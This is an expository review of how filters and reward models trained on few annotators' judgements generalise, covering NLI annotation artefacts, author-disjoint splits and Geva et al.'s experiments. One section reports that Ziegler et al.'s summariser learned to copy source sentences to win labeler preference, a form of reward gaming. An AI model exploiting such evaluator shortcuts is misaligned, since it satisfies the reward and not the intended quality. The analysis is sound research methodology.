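# Do filters trained on a few thousand human judgements generalise to new annotators?

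## Learned filters and what annotators leave in their training data

A learned evaluator is a model that scores or classifies generated text after training on human judgements of such text. Developers of language models use two main kinds. A filter keeps or rejects each candidate text, or picks the best of several. A reward model gives each text a score, and the developer then trains a language model to produce high-scoring text. Developers use both in place of human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. Sometimes the training data consists of only a few thousand judgements from a dozen or so paid annotators.

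Annotators differ in what they accept. For example, one may reject any explanation that merely repeats the question, while another lets it pass. A filter trained on the judgements of twelve people may therefore learn their particular habits rather than the measure of quality its developer wanted, which would also hold for other annotators. The main check is to compare the filter's judgements with those of annotators who supplied none of its training data. What this check can detect depends on how the filter acquired the habits.

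### From samples to a filter

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, used a large version of the generate-then-filter procedure to collect commonsense statements about causes and effects, such as that someone who starts running gets in shape. They generated the statements with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which picks each next word partly at random, so one prompt yields many different texts, some sensible and some not. After removing duplicates, they had 6.46 million statements.

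Then people judged. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, marked a random 10,000 of the statements as correct or incorrect, with one judgement per statement. West and colleagues used 8,000 of these judgements to train a classifier, which they call the critic, and kept 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. Finally the critic scored the whole collection, and they threw away whatever fell below a cutoff. Human raters accepted 78.5% of the unfiltered statements. With the lowest-scoring fifth gone they accepted 88.4%, and with only the top 2.5 million left, 96.4%. (For a comparable collection that people had written by hand, the figure was 86.8%.)

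The procedure works in the sense that raters prefer its output. But each judgement in the sample represents about 650 statements in the collection, so a quirk in the judgements affects many of them.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) needed one explanation for every question, so their filter could not reject every candidate. It takes five GPT-3 samples and returns the one with the highest score. The same error affects a best-of-five choice differently from a cutoff, as the worked example below shows.

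### Authors and raters

In both projects the crowdworkers only judged text, and saving money was much of the appeal. West and colleagues put the cost of a human-written statement at about six cents and that of a machine-written one at about a tenth of a cent. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe moving annotators "from explanation authors to binary judges". In many older datasets, crowdworkers wrote the text themselves. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied such datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*

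Annotators who write examples leave traces in the text, such as favourite words, spelling, sentence length and pet subjects. If those traces correlate with the label, a model can use them as a shortcut. For example, if one annotator writes true statements briefly and false ones at length, a model can score well on that annotator's examples by measuring length.

A rater, meaning an annotator who judges text from another source, leaves no such traces in that text. The machine generated it before the rater saw it, so the rater's habits show only in the labels.

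Some annotators also write part of the text that a model is trained on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which the same users write prompts to a chatbot and rank its replies. A reward model reads both the user's own prompt and the machine-written replies. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore put all of each user's data in either the training set or the test set.

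### What a model learns when nobody tells it who judged

In the notation of Geva and colleagues, x is the text, y is the label and z is the annotator. Developers commonly pool everyone's judgements anonymously, so the model is trained on x and y but not z. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity.

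A classifier with enough data and capacity, trained in the standard way, comes to predict how often each label goes with each text. The rules of probability break that frequency into parts:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The last factor, p(y|x,z), is annotator z's rule, or how often z gives label y to text x. The factor before it, p(z|x), is the probability that z was the annotator, given only the text. The model's prediction is therefore an average of the annotators' individual rules, with weights that depend on how much the text reveals about who labelled it.

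If the text identifies the annotator with certainty, that annotator gets weight 1, the rest get 0, and the model can apply that person's rule. Annotators who write the texts themselves in a distinctive style come close to this. Geva and colleagues found that a model could recognise some prolific question writers from their questions alone. If a team instead assigns machine-written texts to annotators at random, the text carries no information about the annotator, so p(z|x) = p(z) and each annotator's weight is their share of the labels.

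Texts must be assigned to raters at random, and this condition can fail without anyone noticing. If one rater takes a whole batch of texts that happens to be about cooking, words about cooking will identify that rater, even though the rater wrote none of them. The mathematical literature tends to assume that this doesn't happen. Siththaranjan and colleagues average over a distribution of hidden contexts that does not depend on the texts, and *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) gives the same average as an integral over p(z), which does not depend on the text x.

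Now let a new pool of annotators judge the same texts, with q(z) for each person's share of the new judgements. The right prediction for them uses q(z) as the weights. Leaving aside ordinary learning error, the filter is off by

$$\sum_z \bigl[p(z \mid x) - q(z)\bigr]\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

This is zero when everyone judges x the same way, however uneven the weights are. A skewed pool causes problems only on texts that its members judge differently from other people.

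### One strict rater

Take a filter for explanations, and consider only those explanations that repeat the question. One rater supplied 40% of the labels and accepts 10% of such explanations. The other raters accept 80%. With random assignment the filter learns

$$0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.52$$

A new pool without the strict rater accepts 0.80 of them, so the filter is 28 points too low.

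Whether this matters depends on how the filter is used. With a cutoff of 0.5, it still narrowly accepts these repetitive explanations, which does no harm, but it would reject them all if the strict rater had supplied 43% of the labels. With a cutoff of 0.6, it rejects them all, although new raters would have accepted four in five. A filter that picks the best of five explanations ranks one that all raters accept 60% of the time above a repetitive one that new raters accept 80% of the time. Testing on further labels from the original raters does not reveal the problem, because the strict rater supplied 40% of those too, so the repetitive explanations are accepted 52% of the time, exactly as the filter predicts.

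If three different raters judge each text, nobody can supply more than a third of the labels. Majority voting also softens one person's strictness. If the strict rater sits on every panel and the three judge independently, a majority accepts a repetitive explanation with probability 0.67, compared with 0.90 for a panel of new raters. If the developer requires a unanimous vote, the strict rater alone can reject a text, and the probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.51.

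Suppose next that the strict rater judged all the cooking questions and nothing else, so that the topic identifies the rater. The filter now learns an acceptance rate of 0.1 for repetitive explanations about cooking and 0.8 for other repetitive explanations. With a cutoff of 0.5, it agrees with the original raters on 84% of repetitive explanations, compared with 52% for the filter that could only average. But new raters accept 80% of repetitive explanations about cooking too, so on the same mix of texts the filter agrees with them only 56% of the time, compared with 80% for the averaging filter.

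Most reward models, however, learn from comparisons between two texts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual training method, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, ranks texts by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a text to the alternatives. Raters who supply more of the labels still have more influence on the ranking, but how strongly each person feels has no effect. If 60% of the judgements come from people who slightly prefer A to B, and 40% from people for whom A is a disaster, A still ranks above B. They give the example of a college admissions chatbot that learns from mostly high-income customers to leave out a grant for low-income students.

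### Three faults that need separate names

A filter can go wrong by memorising label noise. Annotators make mistakes, hurry and change their minds. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A large model can memorise individual mistakes in its training set, which worsens its predictions on new texts, whoever judges them. An ordinary test set is enough to reveal this, because the model does much better on its training examples than on new ones labelled by the same people.

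A filter fails in a different way when it learns one person's rule as if it were general, as with the strict rater. That rater applies the rule consistently, so more labels from the same person only reinforce it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticises methods that average over hidden context because they lose "persistent annotator identity", the fact that one person's leanings run through many judgements. Four thousand labels from ten raters cover many texts but reflect the leanings of only ten people.

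A model can recognise the annotator, as in the cooking example, only if x contains a clue to z. It can then learn several annotators' rules separately and use the clue to choose between them, without having to blend any of them into its general standard. This inflates its score on familiar annotators. Assigning machine-written texts to annotators at random removes most of the opportunity for this.

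Habits that nearly the whole pool shares fall outside all of this, since new annotators bring the same habits with them.

### Splitting the data by person

A random split assigns judgements to the training and test sets without regard to who made them. If 5,000 judgements from twelve raters are split at random into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, all twelve raters will almost certainly appear in both sets. West and colleagues divided their 10,000 judgements at random. A disjoint-annotator split puts all of a rater's judgements in the same set, for example by training on everything from ten of the raters and testing on everything from the other two.

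In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) contrast an "instance split", which separates texts but lets annotators recur across training and test data, with an "annotator split", which separates annotators but lets texts recur. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses the name "author split" for a split that also lets texts recur. When texts recur, a model may be tested on a text it saw in training with another annotator's label, so the test covers new annotators but not new texts. A developer who wants to know how a filter will perform in use needs to test it on both at once.

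The held-out-annotator gap is performance on data from annotators seen in training minus performance on comparable data from new ones. A filter that agrees with the raters it was trained on 82% of the time and with new raters 75% of the time has a gap of 7 points. Comparable data is hard to get when annotators write the texts, because new writers' texts may just be harder. Geva and colleagues therefore compared each annotator-disjoint split with a random split of the same size, then ran another experiment to separate the effect of difficult questions from that of unfamiliar writers. The comparison is easier when annotators only rate texts, because old and new raters can judge the same ones, as they did for one of Wiegreffe and colleagues' two tasks.

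A small or negative gap between a filter's agreement with its original raters and its agreement with new ones is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. On repetitive explanations, the averaging filter with a cutoff of 0.5 agrees with its original raters 52% of the time and with new ones 80% of the time, a gap of minus 28 points. The 52% figure is therefore a very poor estimate of its agreement with the new pool. The original pool included a strict rater who was hard to agree with, and the new pool does not.

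A single pair of held-out raters may also be unusual, so K-fold testing by annotator group holds out every rater in turn. With fifteen raters in five groups of three, it trains the filter on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been the test set once. The *GroupKFold* routine in the machine-learning library scikit-learn does this and keeps the folds roughly equal in size. It cannot make them equal if the strict rater supplied 40% of the labels. That rater fills one fold alone, and the others share four folds of about 15% each. Whenever one of those four is the test set, the strict rater's share of the training labels rises to 47% and the filter's estimate for repetitive explanations falls to 0.47. With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter now rejects explanations that the held-out raters accept four times in five. When the strict rater is the test set, the filter predicts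 0.80, but that rater's actual acceptance rate is 0.10. The filter therefore does badly on every fold, which no random split would have shown.

### Agreement and average precision

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse than chance gives a negative number. For one of Wiegreffe and colleagues' test sets, a pool of 11 raters gave three judgements on each of 1,250 explanations. The three judgements differed on 391 explanations, so 20.9% of all pairs of judgements on the same explanation disagreed. The raters said yes 29.3% of the time, so random pairs would disagree 41.5% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 20.9/41.5, or 0.50.

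Alpha does not show why annotators disagree. Xu and Jurgens object that it confuses ambiguous material with unreliable annotators. A low value could just as easily come from careful annotators who apply different rules.

Average precision measures how well a filter ranks acceptable texts above unacceptable ones, without fixing a cutoff. To calculate it, we sort the texts from highest score to lowest, find the fraction of texts that are acceptable down to and including each acceptable text, and average those fractions. If the raters accepted the texts ranked first, second and fourth out of five, the fractions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and average precision is 0.92.

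A ranking with no useful information has an average precision roughly equal to the share of texts that the raters accept. Random scores therefore reached 79.3% on West and colleagues' test set, compared with 94.0% for their full critic. This complicates comparisons between pools of raters, since a more lenient pool raises average precision even when the filter ranks texts no better. A filter that gave every repetitive explanation the same score would have an average precision of 0.52 on those explanations with the original raters and 0.80 with the new ones.

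## Artefacts shared by a whole pool of annotators

A shared artefact is a pattern unrelated to the task that most annotators in a pool produce. These artefacts come from habits that a test on new annotators cannot reveal. The best-known examples are from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

SNLI is a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The label records whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is certainly true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or certainly false (contradiction). To build the dataset, researchers showed crowdworkers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. MNLI, a later dataset, was made the same way but with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources. Because the label describes how the two sentences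 relate, it should be hard to guess from only one of them. For example, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, but would be true of a woman giving them away.

### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test examples right, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MNLI the classifier scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label, and on genres outside its training data it scored 52.3% against 35.2%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network and reached 69.0% on SNLI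 and 55.5% on MNLI's development set. Researchers call a model given only part of each example a partial-input baseline.

Most of the cues that gave away the label were simple. Workers often wrote a contradiction by negating something or by saying that people were asleep. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" where the premise had "dog" or "beach". Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or a purpose, which made them longer. Their median length was nine words, whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier relied on many small cues.

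Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. Its largest relative gains over the majority class came on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people had written the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets for which people had only judged ready-made pairs, it did no better than the majority class. This fits the idea that people leave traces in text they write but not in text they only rate, though not every result fits. The model also gained 21 points on a dataset that a program had converted from older annotations, partly because it could use the fact that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. It's debatable whether a model that uses such knowledge about the world is cheating.

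### What stronger models do with the cues

Gururangan and colleagues also retested three leading systems that read both the premise and the hypothesis. The best of them scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts. However, the second group may contain examples that are harder for any reader, which weakens that inference. A system that ignored the premise would also have struggled to reach 72.7% on examples where the hypothesis alone had misled a classifier.

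Those systems predate BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text before it learns a particular task. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that BERT reached 70.1% from SNLI hypotheses alone and 88.3% from both sentences. The hypothesis alone was still about as informative as it had been for the earlier systems.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model that can use the cues actually does. They took examples that a simpler model had solved from the hypothesis alone or by counting words, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, so the hypothesis that she is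 riding her ox in a desert went from a contradiction to an entailment. One of the two researchers edited the examples and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer.

A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would fail on these examples. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, mostly succeeded, although its training data was full of artefacts. On the 300 edited SNLI examples, its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. The paper's summary, "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy", omits this exception. A word-counting model that saw both sentences got 16% overall.

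Later results are mixed. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the question to more tasks and found that reliance on partial-input cues depends on the task and the dataset. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa uninformative premises and found a 23.3-point difference between easy and hard SNLI hypotheses, so the model does rely on the cues when the premise doesn't help. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed words from MNLI examples and tested large language models on the remaining text. In the three most robust models, examples solvable from the hypothesis alone were more robust than others, except when the missing words were function words such as "the" and "of", where they were less robust. Robustness to missing words therefore doesn't show whether a model understands the sentences or remembers the benchmark.

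### Why strangers write the same sentences

Neither of the 2018 teams compared individual workers, so their figures don't show how many people used each trick. Many probably did, though, because the workers all had the same assignment. Captions of photographs mostly describe people doing things, and "asleep" contradicts almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues note that the instructions gave workers no guidance or incentive to find anything less obvious. A worker paid per sentence would also earn less per hour by looking for a subtler contradiction.

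The workers also read the same example. SNLI's guidelines showed the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with three model answers: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The first replaces "dogs" with "animals" and drops the number, and the second adds a purpose. Workers did both in their own hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed them, but did not collect hypotheses from workers who hadn't seen it.

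Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this effect in 14 other datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples and then searched the collected data for it. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the items that workers wrote followed the pattern. In one dataset on the duration of events, all three instruction examples and 87.6% of the test questions contained "how long".

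The match alone doesn't prove that workers copied the examples, since "how long" is the ordinary way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions from the instructions of two datasets, with and without the examples. In one dataset, the share of "how long" questions was 38% without examples and 68% with them. In the other, the share of questions beginning "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. These figures are rough because there were only ten participants, but the examples clearly had an effect beyond that of the task.

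They also compared two sizes of the language model T5 on six datasets. The smaller model scored on average 5.2 points lower on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and the larger model scored 1.4 points lower. When they trained the models only on questions that followed the pattern, the differences grew to 8.6 and 4.4 points.

### Raters who take the same shortcut

Raters can also share a shortcut, and the clearest suspected case comes from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from Scale AI chose the best of four summaries, and the reward model learned from about 60,000 of these choices.

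The summariser learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, a program that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the trained summariser 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

These results were observed, but the explanation for them is inferred. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, they found 26 and 29 accurate. Ziegler and colleagues think accuracy can't fully explain the results, because it doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries. They suspect that some labelers checked for copying because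 it was quicker than checking accuracy. But they didn't observe how labelers decided, and they didn't check the accuracy of the human-written summaries, which may have lost because they contained claims that the source didn't support.

Their agreement figures offer a little support for a standard shared by the labelers. When choosing the best summary of a Reddit post, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, a labeler and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61% (chance would give 25%). But when choosing the happiest continuation of a story, labelers agreed with researchers more often (44%) than with each other (38%).

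Scale's quality control could also spread a shortcut. The company taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into freelancers' work and removed the freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted labelers favoured copied sentences, this procedure would select freelancers who also favoured them.

### Why a test on new annotators misses it

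Let f(x) be the acceptance rate that a filter predicts for text x, n(x) the rate among new raters from the same pool, and t(x) the rate among careful judges who apply the standard that the developer wanted. The filter's error is then

$$f(x) - t(x) = \bigl[f(x) - n(x)\bigr] + \bigl[n(x) - t(x)\bigr]$$

A disjoint-annotator split measures only the first bracket, the gap between the filter's prediction and the pool's acceptance rate, n(x). Suppose that raters in the pool accept 90% of copied summaries, while careful judges would accept 50%. If the filter learns to predict 0.90 and new raters from the pool also accept 90%, the first bracket is zero, but the filter's prediction is still 40 points too high. Recruiting another hundred raters from the pool would make the estimate of n(x) more precise, but it wouldn't help estimate the second bracket, the gap between the pool and careful judges.

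The same happens when annotators write the text. A new SNLI worker who needs a contradiction also writes that nobody is outside, so the shortcut works on the new worker's examples too. A change of writer can even make it work better. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 had written. If we treated GPT-4 as a held-out annotator, the gap would be minus 16 points, for a classifier that never sees the premise. (GPT-4 may have picked up the cues from SNLI itself, which is public.)

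### Tests that can reveal it

To find a shared artefact, a developer has to change something the old and new annotators have in common, such as the instructions. New raters could judge the same summaries after being told to mark down needless copying. If the reward model agrees with them much less than with raters who had the original instructions, it may have learned the shortcut, though the new instructions may also have changed the task. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that, instead of choosing between summaries, labelers describe what is wrong with one, which is harder to do without reading it closely.

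Expert labels estimate t(x) directly, but they are expensive, and experts have their own labelling habits. The OpenAI researchers wrote the summarisation task and still disagreed on the best summary about 40% of the time.

Edited examples need fewer judges, because the editor controls what changes. Srikanth and Rudinger's method can be applied to summaries. A developer could reword a copied sentence without changing its meaning, or replace it with an irrelevant sentence copied from the same article. If a reward model lowers its score for the reworded sentence but not for the irrelevant one, it is rewarding copying.

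A partial-input baseline requires no new labels. The developer removes part of every example, trains a new model on what remains, and tests it on examples with the same part removed. For a filter of explanations, this could mean hiding the question. A high score shows that the labels are predictable without the missing part, but this may not be a flaw in the labels. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut the responses in preference data to the first 40% or 50% of their length and found that reward models trained on them did almost as well as those trained on full responses. The labels might depend on a superficial feature of the opening, or the first half of a reply might be enough to judge it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined how 12 reasoning models answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, and found that they sometimes recalled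 relevant facts or eliminated options.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected by chance, as a sign that it is robust against simple artefacts. These scores are evidence against cues that the tested models could find in the hypothesis alone, but they don't rule out cues that involve both the premise and the hypothesis.

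Feng and colleagues built a dataset to demonstrate the problem. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that neither word identifies the label alone but the pair does. Hypothesis-only and premise-only models can't use the code, while a model that sees both sentences can reach perfect accuracy without understanding either. They found a milder version of the problem in SNLI. Giving the hypothesis-only BERT model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples it had previously failed. For example, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction once it had the word "camera".

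The copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries also can't be detected without comparing them to the article. A baseline that sees only the summary could therefore fail to predict the labelers' choices even if they chose only by copying. A better check would measure how often a baseline predicts those choices using only the share of a summary's sentences that appear word for word in the article.

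## Geva, Goldberg and Berant: models tested on question writers they had not seen

Geva and colleagues looked for habits specific to individual annotators in datasets that recorded who had written each example. They trained models on examples from some annotators and tested them on examples from others, because an individual's habits, unlike shared artefacts, are absent from other people's examples. The results led them to recommend that no annotator contribute to both the training and the test set.

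### Three datasets and their authors

Paid workers wrote the sentences in all three datasets. The part of MNLI that the researchers used has 402,517 sentence pairs from 380 authors. OpenBookQA has 5,457 multiple-choice questions from 84 authors, who each received a scientific fact and wrote a question about it, along with the wrong answers. CommonsenseQA has 11,096 multiple-choice questions from 132 authors, who had to connect two concepts from a database of everyday knowledge.

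A few people wrote a large share of each dataset. The average CommonsenseQA author wrote 84 questions, but the five most productive wrote between about 1,200 and 1,900 each, or 70% of the dataset. The top five wrote 53% of OpenBookQA, including one who wrote 24%, and the top five in MNLI wrote 22%. This is normal because researchers often screen workers and then ask a small group of good ones for as many examples as possible.

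When a few people write a large share of the questions, a model is more likely to overfit to them, because it sees enough of each person's questions to learn their habits. This also inflates the score on a random split, because the same people wrote a large share of the test questions.

For every experiment, Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT.

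### Author codes and author recognition

In their first experiment, Geva, Goldberg and Berant put a code identifying its writer before every example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. If the codes made no difference, the probability of a gain this large would be 0.02 for OpenBookQA, 0.12 for CommonsenseQA and 0.0000005 for MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could easily be chance, while the MNLI gain is small but almost certainly real.

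An author's code contains no science or common sense, so if it helps a model, the right answer must depend on who wrote the question in some way the model hadn't picked up from the text. But a model that could already recognise every author from the text would gain nothing from the codes, even if it relied heavily on the authors' habits. A small gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how recognisable the authors are.

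Geva and colleagues next trained BERT to attribute each example to one of a dataset's five most productive authors or to "other". They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of examples attributed to an author that were really that author's) and recall (the share of the author's examples that the model found). F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top CommonsenseQA authors, 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for the MNLI authors.

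The baseline F1 is higher for more productive authors. A model that attributed every question to CommonsenseQA's most productive author would get an F1 of 0.29 for that author, and the same method would give 0.18 for MNLI's. These baselines are far too low to explain scores of 0.76 and above. However, the experiment doesn't show how the model recognised the authors, which could have been by their style or their subjects. It also doesn't show that a model trained to answer the questions uses the same clues.

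### Accuracy on new authors

The third experiment directly tested whether models generalise to new writers. For each dataset, the researchers held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, trained a model on everyone else's examples and tested it on the held-out writer's examples. They did the same with five groups of five writers who had each written few examples, and compared each result with a random split of the same size.

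The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the random split to the author split. A minus sign means the model did worse on the new authors.

| Dataset | One productive author held out | Five minor authors held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −0.9, −13.5, −5.8, +8.2, +3.1 | −14.7, −19.4, −12.4, −13.7, −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | +4.2, +7.7, −2.8, −3.8, +1.6 | −9.5, +6.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8 |
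| MNLI | −2.5, −3.0, +2.9, +0.8, +4.6 | +2.5, −1.1, −4.6, −1.5, +0.5 |

Scores fell consistently only for OpenBookQA's less productive question writers, by 12 to 23 points in all five groups. Results elsewhere were mixed, and the model did better on the new writer in eight of the fifteen tests with a productive writer.

### Unfamiliar authors and hard questions

A new author can lower accuracy by being unfamiliar or by writing hard questions, and one who writes easy questions can raise it. Let R be accuracy on the random split, and let A_new and A_seen be accuracy on one author's questions when the training set contains none or some of that author's work. Then

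$$A_{\text{new}} - R = \bigl[A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{seen}}\bigr] + \bigl[A_{\text{seen}} - R\bigr]$$

The table contains only the left-hand side. The first bracket is the effect of unfamiliarity, which a test on new annotators is meant to measure. The second is how easy the author's questions are compared with everyone else's.

To estimate the first bracket, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out author's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples at random to keep its size constant. They reasoned that if the author's questions were simply hard, training on a few of them would make little difference to accuracy on the rest. If the model had instead lacked examples from that author, accuracy should recover.

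On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five productive question writers once the model was trained on some of their questions. This included writers on whom it had already done well. For example, before training on any questions by CommonsenseQA's most productive writer, the model scored 4.2 points higher on them than on the random split. It still improved a lot after training on some of them, because the writer's questions were easy and this had masked how much unfamiliarity lowered its accuracy.

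Accuracy on MNLI barely changed. Geva and colleagues conclude that differences between MNLI's authors mostly reflect difficulty, and suggest that the model was more robust because the dataset is larger and the work was spread more evenly. Another possibility is that a held-out MNLI author had few habits that the model hadn't already learned from the other 379. The hypothesis-only baselines showed that MNLI contains cues that give away the label, but many of its authors probably share them.

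### Weak points in the evidence

The researchers ran this control only on the productive authors, so the largest falls, on OpenBookQA's minor authors, have no control for difficulty. These minor authors averaged roughly 9 to 26 questions each, and some may have stopped early because they were bad at the task. The random split also favours productive authors, who wrote most of its test questions and whose questions are common in the training set. The model might have done worse on minor authors even if it had trained on some of their questions.

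A recovery is also limited evidence of author habits, because training can help with difficult subjects too. Suppose one author wrote many questions about magnets. Moving some of them into the training set teaches the model about both that author's style and magnets, and learning about magnets is a legitimate way to get better at the task. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have added somebody else's questions about magnets and checked whether accuracy rose as much.

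The gains reported on CommonsenseQA are also hard to reconcile with the table. If the gain was at least 10 points for each of the five productive authors, the model would score on average almost 12 points above R on their questions. R is the average over all authors in a split where the model was trained on even more of each author's work, so the model's overall average should not exceed R. Since these five wrote 70% of the questions, the model would have to score about 27 points below R on the other 30%. Yet it scored only about 1 point below R on average on the minor authors, whose questions were not in its training data. Unless the authors in between wrote exceptionally hard questions, some of the gains were probably smaller than 10 points.

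Many of the test sets were small, because the groups of minor authors supplied only about 44 to 131 questions for OpenBookQA and about 44 to 100 for CommonsenseQA. With 44 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by 2.3 points. Geva and colleagues ran these tests nine times. On CommonsenseQA the standard deviations were 7 to 11 points, so the mix of rises and falls there means very little. On OpenBookQA they were 5.5 to 8.5 points, and all five results were falls larger than their own standard deviations. If rises and falls were equally likely, five falls out of five would happen by chance once in 32 times. However, repeating the training can't correct for an unusual group of questions, since every run uses the same group.

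Each group of MNLI authors supplied at least 6,000 examples, and the standard deviations were below 1 point. The mix of positive and negative results on MNLI therefore mostly reflects real differences between the groups.

Finally, all the results come from one 2018 model, which got little more than half of the OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA questions right. Learning an author's habits helps a model more when it can't otherwise answer the question, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a stronger model.

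### Later experiments on other datasets

No one seems to have published a rerun of these experiments on the same three datasets with a larger or newer model. The closest study is *What Gives the Answer Away?* by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), which used TVQA, a dataset of 152,545 questions, each with five possible answers, about clips from television series. They trained a large version of RoBERTa on the questions and answers without the clips, so it could answer only from cues in the text and general knowledge.

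When questions by the ten most productive question writers were in both the training and validation data, the model got 50.6% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Yang and colleagues then held out each writer in turn. Accuracy fell for nine of them, by between 1.7 and 20.6 points, and rose by 23.2 points for the other.

These changes mix unfamiliarity with difficulty again, but another of their experiments allows a rough correction. They also trained and tested a model on each author separately, and give the results for four. The author with the 23-point rise is one of them. A model trained on that person's own questions got 90.0% right, while the model trained on the other nine authors got 73.8%. The apparent rise therefore conceals a loss of about 16 points. For the two authors with the largest falls, the opposite is true. Models trained on their own questions got only 31.4% and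 24.6%, and the model trained on other people got about 30% for both. Their questions just contained few usable cues, and unfamiliarity cost the model almost nothing. (The model trained on nine authors presumably had more questions to learn from, so the comparison may understate the cost of unfamiliarity.)

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, followed the recommendation in a new dataset, ANLI. Writers composed hypotheses to fool a language model, and some of them contributed only to the test set. After training on all the available data, RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the full test set and 49.7% on the part by these new writers. The difference was 3 to 5 points for the other models trained on all of ANLI's training data.

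Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible and conclude that their models don't rely too much on writing style. This is a little generous. The full test set includes the new authors' examples, so the difference between familiar and new authors must be larger than the one they report. Before the models had trained on any ANLI data, the difference was less than 1 point, which could mean the gap came from learning the familiar authors' habits. But at that stage the models were scoring at or below the 33% expected by chance, which would have hidden any difference in difficulty.

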